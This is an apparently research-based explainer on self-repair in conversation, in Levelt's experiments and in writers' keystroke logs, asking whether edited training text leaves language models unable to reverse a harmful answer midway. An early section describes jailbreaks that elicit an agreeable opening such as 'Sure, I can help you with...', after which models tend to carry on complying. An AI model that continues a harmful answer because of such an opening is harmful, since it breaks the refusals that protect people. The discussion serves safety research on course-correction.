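# Self-reversal in speech, in edited writing and in language models

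## What is self-reversal, and why does it matter how often text contains it?

Self-reversal happens when people start to say or write something, think better of it, and take it back or drop it. Researchers who record conversation have studied it since the 1970s as part of a wider subject they call repair. More recently, people have begun to ask about it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. These programs learn from vast amounts of written text, which writers have usually edited before anyone else reads it.

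Suppose a friend asks you how to clean a burnt non-stick pan. On the phone, you might say, "Get some steel wool and scrub it, no, wait, don't do that, you'll take the coating off. Soak it overnight." In an email, you might type the same opening, notice the problem, delete it and send only "Soak it overnight." Your friend gets good advice either way, but hears you suggest the bad idea and then reject it only on the phone.

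### Three grades of self-repair

In self-repair, a speaker or writer corrects or changes something they have just produced. The part being repaired is the trouble source (here, the steel wool), and a word or phrase that announces the repair, such as "no, wait", is an editing term. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses "repair" rather than "correction" because much of the repair in its recordings of everyday talk corrected no error. Searching for a name counts as repair, for example, though the speaker has made no mistake. Another speaker began "the bell r-", broke off and said "the doorbell rang", though there was nothing wrong with "bell". Speakers also leave some errors unrepaired, as when a cosmetics seller said "which is the newest fragrances" and carried on.

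Such a broad category makes it hard to measure how often people change course, so it helps to split it into three grades. The mildest is a wording repair, where the speaker only changes a word: "Get some wire, uh, steel wool." The speaker is still recommending the same scourer. In the second grade, the speaker corrects a claim: "Soak it for an hour, no, overnight." The friend would now do something different, but the speaker is still giving the advice they set out to give. In the most drastic grade, the speaker abandons what they had begun to do, as when the instruction to scrub turns into a warning against scrubbing. Only the second and third grades count as reversals.

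Corrected claims are easy to find in the transcripts that Schegloff and colleagues printed. A woman says that a man is going to make his own paintings, and a moment later, "I mean his own frames." Another says she read an interesting story "today", then "maybe yesterday", and then says who knows when. Clear cases of abandonment are harder to find, because people abandon things when they are tired or nobody is listening, as well as when they have judged that they should not go on. For example, a man named Roger asks what the others think, gets two seconds of silence and a "Hm?", and tells them to forget it. He drops his question, but nothing suggests that he thought it was a bad one.

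The closest published match to the three grades is in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983). The psychologist Willem Levelt had 53 Dutch-speaking adults describe patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. He sorted their repairs by the question the speaker might have been asking: "Do I want to say this now?", "Do I want to say it this way?" or "Am I making an error?" The match is loose because Levelt sorted repairs by what had gone wrong for the speaker, while the grades depend on what changes for the listener. For example, Levelt classes "straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" as an error in choosing a word, but the correction also replaces a false statement about the pattern with a true one for the listener.

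In only ten of Levelt's 959 repairs does the speaker reconsider whether to say something at that point, which is the category that seems most likely to contain abandoned actions. Even those ten may not be changes of mind in the sense that matters here. In Levelt's example, the speaker puts two messages in a better order without withdrawing either. The speaker begins "We go straight on", stops to explain that the route comes in at the red dot, and then says to go straight on.

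*Self-repair operation* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023) gives a finer list from conversation analysis, the field that Schegloff and colleagues helped to found. Following Schegloff's later work, it sets out ten things that speakers of English do to a turn in progress. In most of them, the speaker continues the turn in altered form, for example by replacing a word, inserting one or changing the order. Two involve leaving something unfinished. In "aborting", the speaker breaks off and starts a new unit related to the old one; in "sequence-jumping", the new unit is unrelated. Because the list describes only form, it has no separate item for people who stop because they ought not to be saying the thing at all. A speaker who aborts a sentence may only want a better one for the same purpose. Stopping because the thing should not be said is the case relevant to harmful answers, and a count of repairs,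 or even of aborted sentences, can greatly overstate how often it happens.

### Adding and erasing

A spoken repair of any grade leaves the trouble source in place. The literary scholar Walter Ong treated this as a main difference between speech and writing. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), he wrote that a spoken word can't be erased, so a correction only supplements the error "with denial and patchwork". A writer can remove the error, and Ong asked how the reader would then know that any correction had taken place. The critic Roland Barthes made a similar point in *The Rustle of Language*. Speakers can unsay something only by saying more, so "to correct, here, is, oddly enough, to continue".

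A repair is visible if its trouble source stays on the record, and hidden if the producer deletes the trouble source before anyone else sees it. Which kind people make depends a good deal on the medium. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, compared seven personal media. Only letters and email had what they called revisability, which means that the sender can revise a message privately before the other person gets it.

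They explained the consequences by comparing the drawbacks of pausing and of making mistakes in each medium. A pause in conversation is risky because the other person may take it to mean that the speaker has finished or dropped out, so speakers start before they have finished planning and correct themselves aloud. A letter writer can stop for an hour without that risk. Mistakes are also harder to excuse in email than in talk, since the recipient knows that the sender had a chance to fix them. Writers can therefore remove a false start before anyone reads it, and they have a reason to do so.

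The division between speech and writing is not absolute. Levelt thought that speakers check an inner version of what they are about to say. If so, some spoken trouble is never heard, or is heard only as an "uh" with nothing changed after it. Ong held that corrections make an oral performer unconvincing, so performers keep them to a minimum. That may be right for a recital or a speech, but it fits a telephone call poorly. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, describe ordinary talk as following the principle that it is easier to ask forgiveness than permission, so people carry on as if everyone understands and deal with trouble when it arises.

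Someone who had to learn a language from the record alone would learn very different things from the two kinds of repair. In the telephone call, they would see a bad start, the point where the speaker changes course, and the recovery, in that order. However many emails like the one about the pan they read, they would conclude that good advice is good from start to finish.

### How a language model produces text

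A language model is in roughly that learner's position. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, attaches it to the end of the text, and computes a new set of probabilities for the longer text. After "Soak it" the model might give 60 per cent to "overnight" and 20 per cent to "in", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

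P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × P(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has produced. The ordinary procedure never removes a token. A model that has written "Get some steel wool and scrub it" can take that back only by adding "no, wait" and going on, as the speaker on the telephone did.

Engineers can change this. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, mentions a proposal by Cundy and Ermon for models that can backtrack and erase. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can discard a bad idea before the answer begins. Within the reasoning, however, they still discard the idea by adding more text rather than erasing it.

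Levelt argued that people monitor their own speech with the same system they use to understand others, and compare what they hear with what they meant. A language model also processes its own output the same way it processes the user's words, but the generating procedure has no separate step that checks the output against an intention. Whether the model reverses itself depends on the probability it gives, at each point, to a token that begins a reversal.

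Those probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a program has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet a good assistant. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that pretraining is not enough because it is nearly impossible to gather text that covers every task or adequately represents what people prefer. Developers therefore add post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant and teaches it, among other things, to refuse some requests. The textbook describes two widely used approaches, one based on instructions and the other on human preferences. The second typically uses reinforcement learning, in which people's feedback steers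 the model towards the responses they favour.

A model's prior for a continuation is the probability it gives that continuation after pretraining but before post-training. If cleaning advice in the training text that starts by suggesting steel wool nearly always goes on to describe scrubbing, the prior for "no, wait" after that suggestion is low. Post-training can raise this probability, but the prior may still affect how the final model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies such effects by varying what the pretraining text contains about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, then examining the models after post-training.

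A common related idea is exposure bias, the mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used. During pretraining, a model always continues text that somebody else wrote. Where it would have chosen the wrong word, the training procedure supplies the right one before moving on, which is called teacher forcing. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. The worry is that it copes well only with the kind of text it was given to continue in training, so one mistake leads to the next.

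Researchers disagree about how much harm this mismatch does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) pointed out that researchers had worked hard on remedies but had seldom checked how serious the problem was. It proposed giving a model openings from real text instead of its own. If the mismatch does real damage, the continuations should be much better. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors do accumulate and make the text worse, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, fails to capture this. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

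Exposure bias is a different problem from a shortage of visible repairs. A model could learn from millions of telephone transcripts how people recover from slips, without ever being trained on its own slips.

### The claim to be tested

A language model, like a speaker, cannot take back what it has already produced, but it has learned mainly from writers, who can delete what they wrote. This difference leads to the safety claim that a model is unlikely to turn back once it has begun a harmful answer, because the writers it learned from deleted most of their reversals before anyone read them. Here, a harmful answer means any answer to a request that the developers want the model to refuse.

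Several steps of this attractive argument could fail. Speakers must abandon what they are doing reasonably often, not just swap one word for another. Writers must also change course and then delete the reversals; if they seldom start in the wrong direction, editing removes few. The training data must then be short of reversals, even with transcripts, forum threads and other writing that keeps them. Reversals must also be scarce after harmful openings in particular, because a model's expectations there depend on what follows openings of that kind. The overall frequency of "wait" may not reveal whether they are.

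Even if self-reversal is rare in text, that shortage may not determine how models behave. The best evidence that it can comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which used artificial school-maths problems to control everything the models read. Models that saw mistakes followed immediately by corrections did better than models that saw the same amount of error-free text. The error-free models could not catch up by retrying when a detector flagged an error, unless the detector was nearly perfect. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models outside such controlled experiments also often fail to correct their own errors when they have the knowledge to do so. However, its planted errors were in maths and logic, and these are very different from an answer that should never have been started.

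*Alignment Pretraining* also gives a reason to doubt that reversals must be common in training text for a model to learn them. A small amount of text about well-behaved AI, added near the end of pretraining, could work about as well as ten times as much spread throughout. The models tested were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in commercial use. Still, if something similar holds for reversals, a few recovery examples (texts that begin badly and then turn to a correct or safe continuation) added near the end might offset a large amount of prose whose reversals have been edited out.

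A rival explanation does not involve editing. In 2024 *Foundational Challenges* noted that many ways of getting round a model's refusals worked by drawing out an agreeable opening such as "Sure, I can help you with...", after which the model tended to carry on. The survey said that the models of the time lacked "course-correction", probably because post-training had changed the probabilities mainly for the early tokens of a response. After a long enough opening, the post-trained model went back to behaving much like the pretrained one. The survey suggested training on conversations in which the assistant starts to comply, then refuses.

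Whether models can recover is still unresolved. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) looks for signs of recovery in conversations where a user keeps trying to break down a model's safety training, but its analysis is preliminary. Recovering over the course of a conversation is also a looser standard than reversing in the middle of an answer.

The two explanations can both be true. Shallow post-training would explain why the prior takes over once an answer is under way, and edited text would explain why the prior makes reversal unlikely. But the prior might make reversal unlikely even without editing. People who say "Sure, here's how" on the telephone generally do go on to say how, and a model trained only on unedited talk might learn the same pattern. If editing is the cause, such a model should reverse itself noticeably more often than one trained on finished prose.

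## How do speakers correct themselves, and how often do they change course?

Editing can hide reversals from a language model only if people make them. Speech is a good place to check whether they do, because speakers cannot delete what they have said. Conversation analysts have described in detail how people repair everyday talk, while psychologists and speech engineers have counted repairs in telephone calls and in descriptions people gave in the laboratory. None of them set out to count changes of course, so any estimate has to come from sorting the repairs they collected.

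### Who starts a repair, and where

Schegloff and colleagues, whose idea of repair covers much more than correcting errors, concluded that nothing a speaker says is in principle exempt from it. They also separated starting a repair from finishing it, because different people can do each. In one recording, Ken says that somebody likes "that waider over there", Al starts the repair by asking "Wait-er?", and Ken finishes it by answering "Waitress, sorry." A listener can also finish a repair that the speaker starts, as when a speaker can't think of a Mr Watts's first name and the listener supplies "Dan". Some repairs fail. One speaker tries several times to ask whether the other person has records of whom they sent, then gives up with a swear word and explains, "I'm having the worst trouble talking."

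Speakers mostly start a repair in the same turn as the trouble source. A turn is one person's stretch of talk before somebody else takes over. Naomi, asking to stay up late, says "c'd we- c'd I stay up?", cutting herself off to change "we" to "I". If the turn has already come to a possible end, the speaker can still start a repair in the transition space, the brief moment before anyone else talks. Roger says that his group is working on "a different thing", and then adds "the same thing". The speaker can also start a repair in the third turn, after the listener has said something. When listeners start a repair, they nearly always do so in the turn directly after the trouble source.

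This order gives the speaker two chances to make a correction before the listener has any, and listeners often wait a little to give the speaker more time for the second. Schegloff and colleagues give the example of three children playing water tag. Steven, who is "it", counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan could object at "eleven", but she lets him get to ten before she says "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Steven repeats the mistake, and corrects it to "Seven, eight, nine, ten" only after Nancy also asks "Eleven?"

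These habits explain why people correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Speakers get the earliest chances, usually take them, and usually finish the repair within the same turn. Listeners who do step in normally just point to the trouble, as Al did, and leave the speaker to fix it. A listener who understood well enough to supply the right word could as easily have answered, and people tend to hear an outright correction as disagreement. The main exception Schegloff and colleagues noticed was that adults seem to correct children more freely. By a "preference" for self-correction they meant this arrangement of opportunities, not what people want. They gave no percentages and said only that self-correction is "vastly more common".

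So a self-repair need not be a spontaneous one. Steven corrected his own counting, but two other children had to query it first.

### The story that Louise read today

In one exchange from the same collection, a speaker withdraws a claim twice. Louise tells her mother, "I read a very interesting story today." When her mother asks, "Uhm what's that," Louise replies that it was "not today, maybe yesterday, aw who knows when", and that the story is called *Dragon Stew*.

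In her first sentence, Louise reports something she did and asks permission to tell her mother about it. The trouble source, "today", is the last word, so Louise's only chance to repair it before her mother spoke was the moment just after it. Her mother quickly gives the go-ahead, with no sign that anything is wrong. Louise then rejects "today", tries "yesterday" with a "maybe" in front, gives up on fixing the day, and answers the question. She retracts her claim about when she read the story but still tells her mother about it as she had planned.

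In *Third Turn Repair*, Schegloff argues that the mother's question did not cause this repair. Louise would have made it a moment earlier if her mother had not happened to speak first. He also points out that the conversation had already succeeded, since her mother had understood and asked for more, and that the date had little bearing on what they were doing. People sometimes work to get a detail right even when the conversation doesn't require it.

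Other repairs in the third turn do respond to the listener, and these can look more like reversals than they are. In another of the transcripts, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach starts pointing to places, and Annie says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." Annie had never asked about shelters, so she is rejecting Zebrach's interpretation of her question rather than withdrawing it. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer list a more far-reaching version, in which the speaker relabels the whole action, for instance by saying that an apparent complaint was a request or that a serious-sounding remark was a joke. Some people surely do this to escape from something they meant at the time, but even then they present the new purpose as the one they had all along.

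### How speakers catch trouble

Levelt tried to explain how speakers notice their errors as well as how they repair them. A recording of Louise can't show how she noticed that "today" was wrong. Levelt's 53 speakers each described the same 53 dot patterns, and their 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs. That is about one repair for every three descriptions, though one speaker made a single repair and another made 49.

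A typical repair in the collection goes, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue." The trouble source is "left", which should have been a colour. The speaker continues for three more syllables, "again to", and stops. The speaker then says "uh", the editing term, goes back to "from", one word before the trouble, and repeats the phrase with "pink" in place of "left". These steps raise separate questions about how speakers notice the trouble, when they stop, what they say in the gap and how they restart.

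Levelt considered two theories of how speakers notice problems in their own speech. In the first, speakers have direct access to the process of producing speech, and each part of that process has its own check on what it produces. He preferred the second, in which speakers can check only the result, as they would check another person's speech. They can check what they say aloud or their inner speech, the silent version of what they are about to say. If the result differs enough from what they intended, they become aware of the difference and can act on it.

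One of his reasons was economy. People can already detect mistakes in what others say, so a theory in which they use the same ability on their own speech needs no second set of detectors. He also thought that people are generally aware of the products of their thinking but not of the process. Repairs such as "Then right, uh, grey", where the speaker hesitates and changes nothing, suggest that speakers do some checking before they say a word. Levelt called the evidence incomplete.

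*Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech*, Levelt's shorter account of the same experiment, adds that speakers can also inspect a message before they put it into words. A person who decides against a remark at that stage may leave only a pause in the recording. Some changes of mind are therefore hidden even in speech, and no count of audible repairs will include them.

Levelt argued that speakers stop as soon as they notice trouble, although in a quarter of the repairs they carried on for at least a syllable after the trouble source. If they had noticed at once but wanted to finish the phrase, these late stops should have come at the ends of phrases more often than immediate stops. But 66 per cent of late stops came at the end of a phrase, against 74 per cent of immediate ones. Levelt concluded that these speakers had noticed the trouble late, and that people pay more attention to what they have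 said as a phrase comes to its end.

He found one exception, which is that speakers tend to complete a word if there is nothing wrong with it. They broke off inside the trouble source in 23 per cent of the repairs that corrected an error, but in only 7 per cent of those that replaced an acceptable word with a better one. Otherwise they could stop almost anywhere, even after a fragment that could not be a Dutch word. The mechanics of speech don't force people to finish what they have started, so if they seldom abandon an action, it must be because they seldom want to.

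Speakers often correct themselves without an editing term such as "no, wait". They used one in 62 per cent of error repairs and 28 per cent of repairs that only improved the wording. The most frequent by far was "uh". "No" occurred on its own 20 times in the 959 repairs and "sorry" 14 times, with some more in combinations such as "uh, no". A search of the transcripts for explicit words of retraction would therefore miss most of the corrections.

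The restart usually fits the grammar of what came before. Levelt's test was to complete the interrupted phrase and join the repair to it with "and". "To the right is a green, a blue node" passes, because "to the right is a green node and a blue node" is grammatical. "Is he seeing, er, he interviewing patients?" fails, and people don't talk like that even though everyone would understand it. When correcting an error, speakers also copy the original wording closely. They keep the plan of the sentence and replace one part of it, rather than starting again with a different purpose. This helps the listener see at once where the new part belongs.

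### What Levelt's speakers changed

Levelt and his assistants sorted the repairs by what the speaker seemed to be dealing with.

| What the speaker did | Repairs | Share | Example, in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 399 | 42% | "right of pink is a black, er, a blue point" |
| Put something acceptable in a more suitable way | 290 | 30% | "with a blue spot, a blue disc" |
| Hesitated or repeated words, with no change | 236 | 25% | "an orange dot, orange dot" |
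| Replaced the message with a different one | 10 | 1% | "We go straight on or… We come in via red" |
| Became too confused to classify | 24 | 2.5% | |

The 290 repairs in the second row are changes of wording. Speakers most often replaced a vague term with a more exact one, and in 46 cases they cleared up an ambiguity, such as whether "the middle" meant the middle of the pattern or of the paper. The 236 hesitations and repetitions change even less.

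The errors are harder to classify. Eight were in pronunciation and 22 in grammar. The other 369 were wrong words, typically a wrong colour or direction. Correcting a wrong word counts as a reversal because it withdraws a false claim, but the speaker had probably never believed the claim. In 28 of the 187 colour repairs that Levelt could test, the wrong colour was the one the speaker would need next, as in "entrance to yellow, uh, to grey, go on to yellow". About 19 would be expected by chance. Many other mistakes involved similar colours, and the most frequent mistake was "orange" for pink. Levelt concluded that people had mostly picked the wrong word for a colour they had in mind.

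Ordinary conversation has slips of this kind too, including some that turn a statement into its opposite. One of the speakers recorded by Schegloff and colleagues says that people "won't feel obligated to sell", then corrects the last words to "to buy". The listener hears a claim and its withdrawal, but the speaker's opinion has not changed. Louise's "maybe yesterday" is different, because she seems to become less sure of the date as she talks. A count of corrected claims includes both kinds of correction.

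In the remaining ten repairs, about one for every 280 descriptions, speakers replaced the message. The figure is approximate because coders did not always agree. In the largest batch that the same two assistants coded, they agreed at first on 73 per cent of the repairs and had to discuss the others. Even with a few more cases, the category would still be very small.

Speakers also leave many errors uncorrected. Levelt compared every colour name in the descriptions with the patterns and found 472 wrong ones, of which the speakers had corrected 218, or 46 per cent. They corrected 57 per cent of the errors at the end of a phrase but far fewer of those further back, down to about 15 per cent. Levelt treated the uncorrected errors as undetected, though some speakers may have noticed an error and not bothered to correct it, which a recording can't rule out. A learner who had only these recordings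 would find slightly more errors left uncorrected than corrected.

### Rates in conversation

Shriberg (2001), in *To 'errrr' is human*, compared three collections of American speech that are closer to everyday talk than describing dots to a tape recorder. The first consists of telephone conversations between strangers on topics such as sport and recycling, the second of real calls to travel agents, and the third of people planning imaginary journeys by speaking to a computer. She counted disfluencies, which include every "uh" and repeated word as well as repairs that change something.

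Speakers produced about 6 disfluencies per 100 words in both kinds of talk between people, and about 0.8 when talking to the computer. Shriberg thought that part of the gap arose because the computer users could plan what to say before pressing a button to start recording. Speaking to a machine probably contributed too. Her figures can't separate the two effects because the conditions occurred together, although she noted that people are more disfluent in computer tasks without such a button.

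Disfluencies affect six in every hundred words, but most are filled pauses, such as "uh, we live in Dallas", or repetitions, such as "all the, the tools". Fewer change the wording, as in "any health cover-, any health insurance". The type that could include a change of course is what Shriberg calls a deletion and others call a false start. In her example, "it's, I could get it where I work", the speaker drops "it's" and begins a new sentence, evidently still about what they can get at work.

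Shriberg sorted disfluencies by their form because she found their causes difficult or impossible to determine, so her count of deletions is a generous upper limit on abandoned actions. Her comparison of individuals suggests that many deletions have to do with pace. Some people produced many more repetitions than deletions, while others did the reverse, and the "deleters" talked faster. She suggests that fast talkers get ahead of themselves and have to retract provisional starts, whereas slower ones stall by repeating a word until the rest is ready. If so, people who make many false starts do so because they begin speaking sooner, not because they change their minds more than others.

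Filled pauses, repetitions and deletions (false starts) accounted for nearly all of the difference between talking to people and talking to the computer. Substituted words, inserted words and slips of pronunciation were roughly as frequent in all three collections. The speakers talking to the computer, who had time to plan, made far fewer false starts but replaced wrong words at about the usual rate. Shriberg suggests that the three types that became less frequent help people coordinate with a partner, for example by holding on to a turn. Having time to plan may also have reduced false starts.

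### When speakers drop what they were saying

Counting repairs by form cannot show whether a speaker improved a sentence or a decision, which requires examining individual cases. Speakers leave something unfinished in only two of Schegloff's ten operations, aborting and sequence-jumping. Lee (2023), in *Self-initiated self-repairs in Chinese conversations*, goes through his English examples and distinguishes two forms of aborting. Speakers may abandon one wording for another, or they may drop what they were saying altogether.

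Kalin, who has a splinter, twice starts a sentence with "It's just too" and then describes the problem in a different way. While others are discussing a woven blanket, Dave tries to get them to consider how long it took to set up the loom. He starts "But listen to how long it", loses the turn to another speaker, tries again while somebody else is talking, and then drops the point. The sequence-jump comes from the same gathering. Frieda is saying that she is going to talk to someone when she breaks off to ask, "what are you making?", and is told it's a blanket.

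All three speakers abandoned a sentence partway through. Kalin wanted better words, Dave couldn't get anyone to listen, and something in the room distracted Frieda. None of them stopped because they had decided the remark was false, unwise or unkind.

These operations also occur outside English. Lee found all ten in four hours of Chinese conversation, and Holm (2026), in *Selv-initieret selv-reparatur i dansk samtalesprog*, found them in about 2.3 hours of Danish. Both were looking for examples of each type, so their studies show that people abort sentences in these languages, but not how often.

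One of Holm's examples comes closer to second thoughts. A woman named Lis is telling a story and says, roughly, "imagine, then it was just a". She breaks off to query her own word, with something like "well, just and just", and then says that two cars had been dragged onto the central reservation. She seems to have decided halfway through that "just" was the wrong word for what she was describing, though she carries on with her story. Holm points out that she also rearranges the sentence and changes "a" to "two".

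### The listener's part

The clearest changes of position in this literature come after a listener fails to respond. *Pursuing a response* (Pomerantz, 1984) describes three things speakers can do when they expect agreement or an answer and the listener seems to have difficulty giving one. They can clarify what they said, check the facts, or take a different position.

Bolden, Mandelbaum and Wilkinson (2012), in *Pursuing a Response by Repairing an Indexical Reference*, discuss an exchange in which a speaker changes position within two seconds. The speaker asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker asks, "Nothing special?" and the other person says no, everybody takes turns. Following the sociologist Harvey Sacks, Bolden and colleagues treat the first question as one that invites a yes. The speaker takes the silence as a sign that a yes is not coming,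 and reverses the question so that the listener can agree. The speaker gives up an expectation about the cooking that was presumably not very firm.

In a longer example of theirs, Karen complains to her friend Ben about the language in a television programme. He says nothing for half a second, so she spells out the phrase she objected to. He answers "Oh right", which acknowledges the information but doesn't side with her. She then says the programme failed to treat its subject with respect. After a silence of 1.5 seconds, she adds quietly, "I didn't think anyway." Bolden and colleagues describe this as backing down. Karen has reduced a verdict on the programme to a personal opinion, but only after Ben passed up several chances to agree.

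Silence does not reliably have this effect. Emma remarks that some of the young people need a good job, gets no reply for half a second, and says much the same again. Another speaker asks whether anything is bothering the other person, hears nothing, and presses for an answer with "Yes or no" and then "Eh?" Bolden and colleagues mainly found that speakers can also respond to silence by repairing their wording, even when the listener probably didn't need the repair. A helpline worker asks a caller how they heard about "us", and after a tiny gap adds "the helpline". The caller almost certainly knew who "us" was, but the clarification gives them another chance to answer without drawing attention to the missing reply.

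A bare acknowledgement seems to do less than a silence to prompt self-correction. *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction* (Jefferson, 2007) collects conversations in which a listener could have corrected an error but let it go. In one, Claire tells Sara that Sara has a class on "Tuesdays and Wednesdays and Friday". Sara says "Mm hm". Claire changes Friday to Thursday, and Sara says "Mm hm" again. In another, a woman tells her son Edgar that their shared gardener won't work "twice a week with you and twice a week with me". He starts to answer as if nothing were wrong, and she changes the second "week" to "month".

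Both women seem to have caught the slip by themselves, rather than reconsidering because the response was lukewarm. Claire starts to say "Thursday" before Sara has finished her "Mm hm", and Edgar's mother begins her correction while he is still starting his sentence. Each correction changes only a detail: which day a class meets, or how often the gardener comes. Jefferson is more interested in why the listeners let the errors pass, and suggests that they were not following very closely. She thinks that people who have to account for letting an error pass tend to say "I knew what you meant."

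Jefferson also describes a case in which a silence gave the speaker time to correct herself. Jefferson's grandmother Clara, in the passenger seat, complained to Jefferson's mother Bess, "I thought you weren't going to stop at that green light." After a pause, Clara said, "I mean red light," correcting the colour but not withdrawing the complaint. "Red light. That's right," said Bess, a former nursery-school teacher. Bess may have been waiting for Clara to find the mistake or, as Jefferson admits, silently fuming about the criticism of her driving.

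### How much of this bears on abandoned actions

Levelt's count of ten changes of message in 959 repairs is the closest figure we have to a rate, but there are good reasons not to apply it to conversation. His speakers had a fixed, harmless task. They might describe a pattern badly or in an awkward order, but they had no reason to decide halfway through that they shouldn't be describing it. They also spoke to a tape recorder, for someone who would draw the pattern later, so no listener could fall silent, look doubtful or say "Eleven?" The experiment therefore lacked the conditions under which Karen and the person asking about the cook changed position.

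The conversation analysts recorded people who did have such listeners and had much more varied reasons to stop, though they chose their examples to show how self-correction works. Bolden and colleagues can establish that silence sometimes leads a speaker to back down, but not how often it does, or what share of all reversals listeners prompt. To estimate a rate, someone would have to go through a large sample of ordinary talk and judge, for each broken-off sentence, whether the speaker had dropped the purpose or just the wording.

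Speech therefore only partly supports the safety claim. People constantly repair their wording, and they withdraw claims often enough to leave many examples in a transcript, even if a large share are slips of the tongue. It is much harder to find speakers who stop because they decide the whole undertaking is a mistake, like the friend who starts to recommend steel wool. When speakers do change their position, a listener has often helped cause the change, but a chatbot normally has no one responding to it halfway through an answer.

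Shriberg's computer users made few false starts, even though nobody had edited their speech. Having time to plan probably helped, and writers have far more time than those users had. If planning prevents false starts, a finished text might contain few of them partly because the writer made few, and not only because the writer deleted them.

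## What happens to a writer's false starts and abandoned arguments?

Writers make false starts even when they have time to plan. In one set of recordings, students each revised a single short text about 110 times while writing it. Readers of the finished texts would see none of these revisions. Most of the revisions only fixed small slips, though, and the safety claim depends on how many were changes of mind.

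### How researchers watch people write

The recordings come from keystroke logging, in which a program notes every key press and mouse click as a person types, along with the time and cursor position. Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025), in *The KLiCKe Corpus*, compare this with older methods. Asking people to think aloud can disrupt their writing, and asking them about it afterwards relies on their memory. Logging doesn't interrupt the writer, and researchers can use the log to rebuild the text as it stood at any moment. The log misses any change of mind that comes before the writer presses a key, just as Levelt's recordings missed remarks that speakers silently rejected.

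Counting backspaces is a crude way to measure revision, because one change may take a single key press or fifty. *Automated extraction of revision events from keystroke data* (Conijn, Dux Speltz and Chukharev-Hudilainen, 2021) uses a larger unit, the revision event. It starts when the writer deletes something, or moves the cursor elsewhere in the text and adds something there. It includes typing any replacement, and ends when the writer begins another revision or goes back to producing new text. A simple program can find where each event starts, but people have to judge where most of them end, because the log doesn't mark where the replacement stops and new text begins.

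Conijn and colleagues illustrate this with a very short log:

| Keystrokes | The writer deletes | The writer types | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | | I wriet | I wriet |
| 8–27 | wriet | write every day | I write every day |
| 28–61 | every day | novels and poems. Some ti | I write novels and poems. Some ti |
| 62–85 | e ti | edays I do not write | I write novels and poems. Somedays I do not write |

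A reader sees only "I write novels and poems. Somedays I do not write", but the writer typed 67 characters and deleted 18 of them. The writer retyped "wriet" to fix a typo, and "Some ti" was probably the start of "Some times", which means nearly the same as "Somedays".

Deleting "every day" is more interesting because the writer first claims to write every day and ends by saying that on some days they don't. On the telephone, this might have come out as "I write every day, well, not every day", and the listener would have heard the writer make the claim and withdraw it. The reader gets two consistent statements. Even with the whole log, we can't tell why the writer made the change. They may have noticed that "every day" was false, or they may just have wanted to mention the novels first.

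### How much people delete

The KLiCKe corpus contains logs for 4,992 argumentative essays. Tian and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, between January and November 2022. Each person had 30 minutes to answer one of four questions adapted from an old college admission test, such as whether people achieve more by cooperating or by competing. Participants were told to write at least 200 words without reference materials, and they saw a warning if they stopped for more than two minutes or switched to another window. The team discarded about a third of the submitted essays because they were plagiarised. The median writer of the remaining essays made about 3,000 keystrokes.

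The corpus paper defines a deletion share, the number of characters a writer deletes divided by the number they produce, but gives no average for it. *Argumentation in L1 and L2 Adult Writers* (Tian, 2023), a doctoral thesis, reports averages for 400 essays that seem to come from the same corpus. Half the writers were native speakers of English. Annotators marked the parts of each finished essay, such as its overall position, its claims and its evidence, and Tian then identified the keystrokes that had produced each part. The average deletion share was between 7 and 10 per cent for every kind of part, among both native and non-native speakers.

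That may be a fair estimate of how much people delete while producing text that survives, but it is a poor guide to abandoned arguments. Tian started from the finished essay and worked backwards. If somebody typed a whole argument and then deleted it, the method will tend to miss those keystrokes because they don't belong to any part of the finished essay.

The finished essays change direction in places where the writer raises an objection in order to answer it, but this doesn't mean the writer has changed their mind. The instructions explained that an argumentative essay includes counterarguments and rebuttals, and annotators found 85 counterarguments among the 1,050 parts they marked in the native speakers' essays. The objections left in the essays are probably the ones the writers felt able to answer.

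Writers also change arguments by inserting text. In the same sample of 400 essays, Tian and colleagues found that better essays tended to have a smaller share of deletions and a larger share of insertions into earlier text, though both effects were small. They suggest that many deletions fix spelling and grammar at the point where the person is typing, whereas insertions more often alter the meaning. A writer who doubts a claim can go back and put "in most cases" in front of it without deleting anything, but the reader still can't tell that the claim was once unqualified.

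### What the revisions change

Finding out what revisions do requires examining them one by one, as Conijn, Dux Speltz and colleagues did in *A Process-oriented Dataset of Revisions during Writing* (2020) for 65 students at an American university. Twenty graduate students summarised an academic article. Twenty undergraduates wrote an argumentative essay, for example on whether computers are a barrier to real friendship, and 25 non-native English speakers wrote on similar questions. Five trained annotators replayed the typing, with a marker showing where the student was looking, and classified 7,120 possible revision events.

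| What the revision did | Average share |
|---|---|
| Fixed a slip of the fingers | 50.8% |
| Changed the wording | 21.0% |
| Corrected the grammar | 9.0% |
| Changed the punctuation | 6.4% |
| Changed the meaning | 13.9% |
| Changed a subtopic or the aim of the text | 0.0% |

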